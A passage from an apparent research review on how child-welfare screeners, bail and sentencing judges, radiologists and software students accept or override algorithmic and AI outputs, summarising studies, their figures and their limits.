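Cheng and colleagues visited the office in July 2021 and saw several such facts affect screening decisions. The same ten researchers described the visits in two papers, one with Hao-Fei Cheng as first author and the other with Anna Kawakami. In one case from Cheng's paper, a judge had told the county to look into the family of a child who was already locked up. The family had a long history with public services, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report because a home visit could do nothing for a child who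 was not at home. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) describe a case where the score was low but the caller had given worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The software had no record of the visit, and workers chose to investigate.

Workers also asked why a record existed. A string of earlier reports tends to raise the score, but screeners knew that some came from separated parents who kept reporting each other. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one screener who dismissed a parent's prison term from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That is a reasonable judgment about one family, but research on prediction shows that people often forecast behaviour less accurately than statistical models, partly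 because a good story about an individual can be wrong.

Experience may also have mattered. Most of the screeners working in 2016 and 2017 had learned to read the records before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would resist errors as well as they did. By 2021, at least four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool.

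Showing workers only the score, without reasons or a list of inputs, may also have helped. A list of inputs might have let them discover the fault, but it might also have led them to think they no longer needed to open the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### Doubt, workarounds and pressure to agree

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They found that workers used the score every day but knew little about how it worked. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So workers experimented by betting on what a family's score would be, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative. Some of their conclusions were wrong. Many thought that adding people to a report always raised the score, but in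 the model a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor ran the same report several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason, which did not help her trust the tool.

Several workers also felt they should not disagree too often. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory flag. Nobody knew of an official limit, but some believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months. A supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some workers admitted that they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgment.

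The override form, which required a written explanation, added to the pressure. The tool's designers wanted it to make people reflect, but workers found it tedious, and some went along with the score to avoid it. Workers could also use the form to report a doubtful score, but they often heard nothing back or received an explanation of why the score was right, and some gave up. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they now disagreed with the tool less than they once had. This is only their recollection, but it suggests that the resistance of 2016 and 2017 may not have lasted.

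People also sometimes misjudge their own independence. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. Researchers then watched that screener switch from closing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, saying, "I have to recommend it". The score was below the mandatory level, so no rule required the switch.

Supervisors also faced pressure from caseworkers, who complained when they were sent to families who did not seem to need a visit. Supervisors found these decisions hard to explain because the caseworkers had not seen the score.

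All four supervisors and some screeners said the tool helped when they were unsure, and one screener thought it could correct for her own reaction to something like a dirty house. Scores in the middle range helped least, and workers generally disregarded them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found the same habit in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, explained disagreements by pointing to the algorithm's reliance on history and its ignorance of context, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. The transcripts showed no sign of principled resistance to algorithms. The caseworkers' explanations may be sound, but people could also use them to defend a decision they had already made.

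### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' actual decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the software decided alone and the county investigated every report with a score of 15 or more. The county later sent them better data, and *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives corrected figures. The last row of the table uses the same data but applies a stricter hypothetical policy, under which the county would investigate only reports with the mandatory flag.

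| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Workers kept the gap much smaller than the software would have made it. The comparison is a little unfair because the first hypothetical policy calls for far more investigations than the county carried out, but even under the stricter policy, the gap is wider than the workers'. The workers' own gap hardly changed when the tool arrived, so it is more accurate to say that they prevented the tool from widening the gap than that they used it to narrow one.

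They did this largely by discounting a family's contact with public services. The county's data includes a poor parent's visits to a public clinic but not a richer parent's visits to a private therapist. Since Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, discounting it narrows the racial gap even if the screener never thinks about race. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome", though five screeners did consciously allow for racial bias in who gets reported.

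A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because children in one group might need help more often. The effect of discretion also depends on who holds it, since judges who departed from risk scores have sometimes widened racial gaps.

### The missing outcomes

The Allegheny studies show that workers departed from the score, often for good reasons, but they can't show how many children were better off as a result. When the county closes a report without a visit, nobody learns what a visit would have revealed. If no one calls again, the child may be safe, or someone may have noticed a problem and not reported it. This uncertainty matters because in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had already been the subject of a report that nobody investigated.

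The decision also affects the outcome that researchers use to judge it. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone made another report within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. But children rarely enter foster care unless someone investigates, so a child whom the tool would have flagged is less likely to be removed if workers decide not to investigate, however dangerous the home.

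The results were also fragile. In the original data, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time and workers with the tool 46.5%. In the corrected data, the order reversed, with the tool alone at 48.4% and workers with the tool at 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from this evidence which was more accurate.

Foster care placement is an imperfect measure of danger, because many families need help that doesn't involve taking the child away. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, found a group of reports that screeners treated as high-risk but that models trained to predict foster care did not rank highly. The screeners may have seen a danger that the models missed or, as the paper acknowledges, shared a mistaken belief.

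Workers also objected to the comparison because they were mainly trying to find out whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted events over the next two years. The county wanted the longer view to complement the workers' shorter one, but several workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not know how to combine the two.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Hospital records avoid much of this problem, because they exist for children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used them in a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, read out each new report and decided together whether to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the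 risk of foster care. Workers could look up nearly all the information behind the score themselves, and the score did not account for the new allegation.

Children in households with a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. The tool also reduced the share of children in the worst 1% of the index by 60%, though Grimon and Mills had not planned to test this.

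The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores, so the benefit did not come from obeying the score. Within that total, they investigated more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Their notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, they paid more attention to things outside the score, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. The benefit was greatest in complicated reports. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score measured how much danger a child was in, while the workers also considered whether another visit would help.

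For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group of families for whom the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated the result instead, and concluded that workers who had the score probably made better decisions than the software would have made alone. They also estimated that requiring teams to investigate high scores would not have improved outcomes. That estimate is evidence against a flag like Allegheny's, but it comes from a simulation, and the Colorado county is richer and whiter than most. The trial's encouraging findings on race are tentative because only about 4% of the children were Black.

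The Colorado workers were also under less pressure to agree with the score. Managers encouraged them to consult the tool, which they did in at least 73% of decisions, but they faced no penalty for not using it. Their training included examples in which the score should not determine the decision, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. Like Allegheny's screeners, they heard the full allegation before they saw the score. The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who had none, so it cannot separate the effect of these arrangements from the tool's.

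### How the county uses the tool now

Allegheny County had fixed the fault by 2018 and says it introduced a second version of the tool in December of that year. This version predicts only foster care and no longer uses records of public benefits. It considers the new allegation only through broad categories, such as neglect or parental drug use. The county also added a low-risk label, which makes closing the report the default unless a supervisor overrides it, so the rules can now discourage an investigation as well as encourage one.

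The county still describes the score as additional information for use alongside clinical judgment. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter critical of such tools, reports that a federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities had been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports that in July 2026 the federal government closed the first round of applications for a $6 million programme to pilot predictive software in child welfare, including at hotlines.

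## Judges who departed from pretrial risk scores

Bail courts, like the Allegheny hotline, have missing outcomes, since nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But many courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and courts in Wisconsin and Utah have given judges risk scores in a random selection of cases. This randomness helps researchers estimate whether judges improve on a score when they override it. In the city with the most detailed evidence, about one judge in ten improved on the score.

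### The bail decision and the score

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for his case to finish. She can release him on his promise to come back, add conditions such as drug treatment, demand cash bail or keep him in jail. Her main concern is whether he will miss a court date or commit another crime, not whether he is guilty.

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates a defendant's pretrial risks from age and eight facts about criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can reject.

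The recommendation formula includes a local choice about how much risk to accept. A judge can therefore agree with the tool about a defendant's risk and still override the recommendation because she would accept more or less risk. Such an override is not evidence of how well she predicts behavior, so researchers have to separate it from one based on a different estimate of the defendant's risk.

### Kentucky's drift back to earlier practice

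After a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in Kentucky, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. The rise was larger among people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the law's effects, told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

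This drift was re-engagement only if judges were weighing each defendant afresh. They may have found the scores misleading, or they may have stopped reading them and returned to habit. Release rates don't show which explanation is right or whether judges were jailing the right people.

Some of the tool's influence on Kentucky bail judges came from its explicit recommendations rather than its predictions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Camner McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the tool's predictions stayed the same. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge, for instance by reducing the blame she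 would take if a released defendant committed a crime.

Some judges also cite scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which is based on interviews in four large criminal courts. These judges were under pressure from caseloads, the law and public scrutiny. Elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, so following the tool more closely brought no clear gain in safety.

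### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave judges a printout of the PSA only when the case number ended in an even digit. They assigned cases this way for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), judges with or without the printout also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, home and family. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. In the table, "release" means release without cash bail.

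| | Judges without the score | Judges with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Released when the tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's data, those judges followed it about 75% of the time, and judges who had not seen the recommendation made decisions that agreed with it 70% of the time, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points and left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged.

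To measure accuracy, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of mistake, releasing someone who then misbehaved and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved if released. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. Because access to the score was random, defendants whose judges saw it and defendants whose judges didn't should include about the same share of people who would behave if released. If judges with the score release more of these people, they must be setting bail for fewer. This gives the difference in mistakes between the groups, but not the total in either.

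Access to the score did not detectably change the accuracy of judges' decisions, and judges who saw it were no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. These results come from one county. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the trial to examine how the trial's estimates depend on the responsiveness of the judges involved.

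The tool would have done worse than the judges on missed court dates and violent crime if it had decided alone, but this may largely be because it was stricter. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, whereas judges set it in about 25%. Only 5% of cases led to a new violent offence, so most of the extra bail would have been imposed on people who would not have been violent. Judges could do better than the tool on this measure by being more lenient, even if they were no better at recognising who was dangerous.

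In Utah, judges were harsher than the PSA's recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, covering 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges made the first bail decision from a file without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who had not seen it set cash bail in about 80% of cases, and seeing it reduced that to about 72%.

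Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended release, those the Utah judges assigned cash bail were rearrested within two years more often than those they released. The rates were 14.0% and 9.8% in cases decided without the score, and 14.8% and 11.8% in cases decided with it. The judges may have noticed real signs of risk in the files. But bail can change what people do, so these raw rates do not show what the defendants assigned bail would have done if released.

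Imai and colleagues also object to judging decisions by risk alone. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would prevent it. Bail makes no difference for some people and makes a new crime more likely for others. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because bail would not help may have good reason to override the tool, even if the defendant is later rearrested.

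### Sixty-two judges compared with their tool

A judge who overrides a risk score may know something relevant that the software does not, such as that the defendant has just entered drug treatment. Or she may be adding bias and noise by reacting to his race, his manner or a bad case she heard last week. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what happened to the defendants.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of them and detained 12% of those the tool would have released, overriding the tool in 18% of cases overall. Judges were legally required to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which makes a good decision easier to define.

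To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared how many of those 80 missed court or were arrested again with how many would have done so among the 80 the tool ranked safest. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants the same way would release the same 80, so her overrides would neither help nor harm her result.

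The judge will have jailed some of the 80 defendants the tool would have released, so their misconduct if released can't be observed. The court rotated judges through shifts, so judges who worked at similar times saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants she released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had gone free. Without using the chance assignment of defendants to judges, the missing outcomes would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

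An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool at the same release rate, while the other 10% did better. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk.

An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random. This estimate rests on comparing the misconduct rate among released defendants, 15.9%, with the estimated rate if everyone had been released, 14.7%. If both figures are right, judges jailed people who were on average less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point and the 69% has a standard error of 14, so this finding is much less certain than the comparison with the tool.

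The differences between judges were fairly stable. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Neither her years of experience nor how often she overrode the tool predicted how well she did. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more accurate group.

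These results don't support a simple rule for courts about overrides. Banning overrides would have reduced misconduct on average, but would also have lost the benefit of the best judges' overrides. Giving discretion only to those judges would be hard, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably.

### What the more accurate judges used

Angelova and colleagues compared two groups of judges. The less accurate group contained judges who, based on the data, were at least 90% likely to do worse than the tool. The more accurate group contained everyone else, so some of its members may have been worse than the tool too. Both groups treated age, criminal history and the tool's other inputs in much the same way, and the differences between them seemed to come from information outside the tool.

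One test built models to imitate the decisions of the more accurate and less accurate judges, using only the tool's inputs. The two models performed about equally well. The more accurate judges did better than their model, which suggests that their departures from their usual pattern contained useful information. The less accurate judges did worse than theirs, as one would expect if their departures were mostly noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to imitate judges reduced crime more than the judges did.

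Judges usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so much of the extra information came from the written report. Besides the score, the report described the charges and sometimes included a pretrial officer's warning, for example that the defendant had threatened a victim. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, which were weak predictors of misconduct, and too little to a charge of violence against an adult or an officer's warning, which predicted it well.

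The less accurate judges also reacted more to bad news. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been accused of a homicide or another serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the other judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and almost not at all for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not fall detectably, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. This is some of the best evidence for the noise explanation, because the earlier case gave judges almost no information about the unrelated defendants who came next.

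In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more accurate ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money when deciding on cash bail, and less on demographic factors such as race. The survey is small and the differences are only just distinguishable from chance, but the answers fit the court records, which show that the more accurate judges set cash bail less often and more often required drug or alcohol treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim.

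Because of that last difference, these judges' results may not mean they were better at prediction. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, their defendants would do better even if the judges had no special skill at choosing whom to release. The judges would still have used their discretion well, by helping people after release.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing judges weigh deserved punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so their departures are harder to interpret. In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. *Judging Risk*, a set of studies including a survey of judges, found that judges' use of the tool varied greatly and that they were divided over risk assessment.

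Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the tool's advice, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. The racial pattern suggests bias but does not prove it. Leniency towards someone with a job is more ambiguous, because the judge may think the job makes him less likely to reoffend, or she may simply not want him to lose it. She may also give a 19-year-old a short sentence because she thinks him less to blame, even though she knows that young people reoffend more, and in that case the sentence is not a failed prediction.

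Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, the true increase would be larger. As in Kentucky, the tool's influence on judges weakened over time.

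Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also see no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, since overrides are common and seem to be getting more common. Override rates alone are not enough to establish that second conclusion.

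## Radiologists who questioned the tool and radiologists who did not

Court records can show which judges improved on a risk score, but not what a judge did right after disagreeing with it. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched radiologists respond to such disagreements as they happened. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months with 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They observed more than 1,000 diagnoses over 500 hours, including some without AI, and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their thinking aloud because they were training students and junior doctors.

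Three departments used AI tools, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for bone age. Bone age measures how mature a child's skeleton is and helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. Radiologists in all three departments formed their own opinion before considering the tool's result, and all were broadly positive about new technology. But only the chest radiologists, who diagnosed lung cancer, regularly used the results in their final diagnoses.

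| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in slices as thin as 1 mm, with adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Eight mammogram images, earlier mammograms and patient records, sometimes ultrasound or MRI | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| What the tool showed | A circle around each suspected nodule (a small growth) | A star, triangle or plus sign on each suspicious spot | An age in years and months, marked normal or abnormal |
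| How often it differed from the radiologist's first view | In most cases | In a large majority of cases | In about two-thirds of cases |
| Usual response | Examined each mark and often revised the diagnosis | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them | Looked at the same images again and kept the first answer |

The lung and breast tools sometimes failed to mark a spot that worried the radiologist, but far more often they marked spots she had not flagged. The bone-age tool gave a different age from hers, although in published tests it had matched radiologists' judgments of normal or abnormal more than 95% of the time. Two different ages can both fall within the normal range, so some of the bone-age disagreements may have made no difference to the child's treatment.

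### Why unexplained results raised doubt

None of the tools gave reasons, so users couldn't tell why a tool had produced a particular result. Lebovitz and colleagues call this opacity. One breast radiologist, Dr C, was looking at calcifications, tiny flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. The tool had marked some but not others that looked identical to her. Either she had missed something or the tool was wrong, and she couldn't tell which from the marks. If a colleague had pointed to the same flecks, Dr C could have asked for an explanation.

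The tools' second opinions often increased radiologists' doubt, whereas a second opinion normally reduces it. Radiologists couldn't easily assume that the lung and breast tools were wrong, because published research suggested that these tools found cancers about as well as radiologists did. In the children's department, the tool made radiologists unsure about a task they had considered simple. Dr D disagreed with it so often that she wondered whether she knew how to read bone ages.

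A leader of AI research at Urbanside argued that tools don't need to provide explanations if users can see that they perform well. High average accuracy is a good reason to trust a tool when the radiologist knows nothing else about the case, but a weaker one when she has already studied the scan and has evidence against the tool's result.

The bone-age software could have produced a map of the parts of the X-ray that most affected its answer, but Urbanside had not installed that feature. Dr D and a colleague could only guess whether the tool relied on the wrist bones. If it did, they might have had a reason to disagree with it.

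### How the chest radiologists questioned a result

Lebovitz and colleagues call the ways experts relate a tool's result to their own knowledge "AI interrogation practices". A chest radiologist first searched the whole scan herself, then clicked to see the tool's circles. She zoomed in on each unexpected circle and scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule stops abruptly. She changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and looked for it on earlier scans, since a spot that has not changed for years is probably harmless. Then she rejected the result, accepted it or combined it with her own view.

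For example, the tool circled three spots that Dr T had not flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Dr F checked two unexpected circles and found that they marked normal bone, which can look like a nodule where it protrudes into the chest. He rejected both and felt more confident in his diagnosis.

Neither of them learned how the tool worked, but they could still check its result because the scan contained the evidence they needed to decide whether a spot was a nodule.

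The chest radiologists also came to depend on the results. When the results failed to load one afternoon, Dr V messaged and then phoned a technician, worked on another case while she waited, and reluctantly wrote her report without them. She explained that the tool occasionally found something real that she had overlooked. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that even professionals who question a tool may reproduce its errors if they routinely end up endorsing it.

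### What the other two departments did

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked spots and, as Dr G put it, "blew off" the result. Many marks were on scars or on calcifications that had not changed for years. They also ignored the tool when it left a worrying spot unmarked. Dr I said nobody could cancel a biopsy on the basis of a missing mark.

Ignoring the tool may have led to some unnecessary tests. In one case, a colleague of Dr L called a patient back because of a suspicious area that the tool had not marked. Dr L examined new images a week later and judged the area benign. Radiologists often judged such areas benign after extra imaging. But the tool will seem right to have left an area unmarked whenever that area turns out to be benign, and Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term records to show how many cancers it had also left unmarked.

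In the children's department, Dr D judged one boy's bone age to be between eight and nine, while the tool put it close to ten. She questioned the tool's result and went back to the same X-ray and textbook to try to find out why it differed from hers. She found no new evidence to test it against, so she kept her answer.

Lebovitz and colleagues call what happened in both departments "unengaged augmentation", in which people either ignore the tool or accept its results without much thought. They argue that this is close to automation. That describes blind acceptance well, but the radiologists they observed mostly ignored the results. A breast radiologist who dismisses every mark still makes the diagnosis herself, much as she did before the tool arrived, but with an extra step. She is overriding the tool without re-engaging, which isn't automation bias.

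### Time, expertise and the cost of checking

Time explains more of the difference between the departments than expertise does, because senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Each breast radiologist evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. Spending one more minute per patient on the tool's marks would add over an hour and 40 minutes to the day. Radiologists in the children's department did seven or eight bone-age assessments on some days, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses. Lebovitz and colleagues give no such figures for the chest radiologists, who were also under pressure to work quickly but thought the extra time worthwhile.

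They had good reason to, because the lung tool helped with the part of the job they found hardest, finding every nodule. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormal spot was malignant than to find it, and a mark alone doesn't help much with that decision. Some still valued the tool for very dense breast tissue, where small calcifications are hard to see.

The available evidence also affected whether radiologists questioned the tool. A chest radiologist could examine a suspected nodule in images taken from several angles and on several dates. Like the Allegheny screeners, who could open a family's records, she had information that didn't come from the tool. Breast radiologists also had plenty of evidence, but little time to review it again for each mark. The bone-age task was quick, but it used a single X-ray, so there was little more to examine.

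Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether professionals question a tool depends on whether it can reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how rich their other sources of evidence are. This explanation is plausible, but three departments are too few to separate these influences, especially as each used a different tool for a different task. A better test would have all the radiologists use the breast tool and give some of them more time.

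### What one hospital can and cannot establish

Because the three departments were in the same hospital and used similarly opaque tools, the study shows that opacity doesn't always stop professionals from questioning a tool. It also shows that forming an opinion first isn't enough to make them question it. But the study doesn't report how many diagnoses each department changed or how patients fared later, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate or a wrongful override rate. The chest radiologists felt more certain after questioning the tool, but they may not have been right more often.

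Urbanside also had ample resources, leading experts and high standards. Lebovitz and colleagues expect less questioning at hospitals with less money, though they did not study any such hospitals.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers a much larger sample from a different American health system. It examines 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read before and after the introduction of a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists and the tool agreed on 96.7% of the scans it assessed. Agreement was probably so much higher than at Urbanside partly because this tool gave one yes-or-no answer per scan, while at Urbanside a single extra mark counted as a disagreement.

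Radiologists rejected about 30% of the tool's positive results in its first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, become less critical, or worried about their liability if they missed a clot that it had flagged. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Individual radiologists also differed widely. Some still rejected half of the positive results after several years, while others accepted nearly all of them. As at Urbanside, experience made no clear difference.

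The system recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the tool's positive results. Agreement was 81% among both those who did so least (8% of alerts) and those who did so most (45%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who did so least tended to bypass the tool, while those who did so most examined its results critically. If so, opposite habits led to the same override rate, and the two groups resemble Urbanside's breast and chest radiologists. Cursor movement is a crude measure, though, because a radiologist can study the scan itself without touching the tool's image.

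Later scans don't reliably show who was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot against the tool's advice. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the tool agreed that the later scan showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have cleared some clots. Only 3.8% of patients had such a follow-up scan, and they were probably not typical.

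Breast radiologists elsewhere seem to have trusted their tool more than those at Urbanside did. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which Chen and colleagues tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test used 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm. Where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 32% higher when they read without the AI. With only 14 such mammograms, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

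This result is consistent with what Dr I said about biopsies, because Dr I was describing a spot that had already caused concern. Radiologists probably find it easier to stand by a suspicion when the tool shows nothing than to keep searching for a cancer that neither they nor the tool has found.

### Students who handed over their judgment to AI

The chest radiologists could check a result because they already knew how to read a scan. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied people who often lacked the equivalent knowledge. The researchers surveyed 43 senior software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada and held focus groups with eight of the course's 16 teams. Each team spent a semester designing and building a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI. The comparison with radiology is loose because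 the AI did much of the students' work instead of advising them on a decision.

Some students described a cycle that began with tight deadlines and unfamiliar technology. Twenty of the 43 had no experience of web development. They had AI set up the project, and then couldn't follow the code it wrote. When the code failed, they asked AI to fix it or switched to a different model, so they still didn't understand the problem. When a moderator asked one group what they did with answers they couldn't check, one student said, "Cross your fingers," and four others nodded.

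These students already knew that AI could be wrong, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning. Several felt ashamed of depending on it or stopped caring about the project. Cassee and colleagues think this loss of interest kept the cycle going, because students who no longer cared had little reason to learn enough to check the code.

Students who kept or regained their judgment mostly credited knowledge and experience. One, who had used the same technology in an earlier job placement, said they had reviewed all the AI's code and could fix any problem in it. Another team relied on AI without checking until its project "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching tutorials on its software framework and concluded that AI could not handle it alone.

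The teachers helped by relaxing deadlines and adding a lecture and a practical class on working with AI. One student said the lighter workload left time to research things instead of just asking AI to do them. Other students had AI work in small steps they could test, or edited its plan before it wrote any code. Small steps make AI's work easier to check, as does a circle around one spot on a CT scan.

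Caring about the work also seems to have mattered. Students who exercised judgment had opinions about what good code looked like, and one wanted to write more of it by hand as the course went on. But students may have cared more because they understood more, and the focus groups can't show which came first.

These findings rest on students' own accounts, which they gave in front of teammates after the project ended. The researchers left out teams with serious conflicts and did not test whether students understood their code as well as they said. The researchers also chose the word "surrender" themselves and did not discuss it with the students. The deadlines, the teaching and the students' experience all changed during the same few months, so nobody can say which helped most. Still, the accounts revealed problems that multiple-choice surveys had missed. In those surveys, nearly everyone said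 that AI saved time or helped their team reach its goals. An employer who asked staff only whether a tool was useful could miss the same problems.

### Experts who could not overrule the decision

The radiologists and students were free to reject what the software produced. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) covers three groups who could not easily do so: loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. In each workplace, software took over a decision that the experts used to make, but the experts still had to explain it to customers or managers. Mayer and colleagues used observation and interviews to find out how the experts kept their authority, by which they mean that clients accept the decisions experts present. An expert can keep this authority even when the decision is bad.

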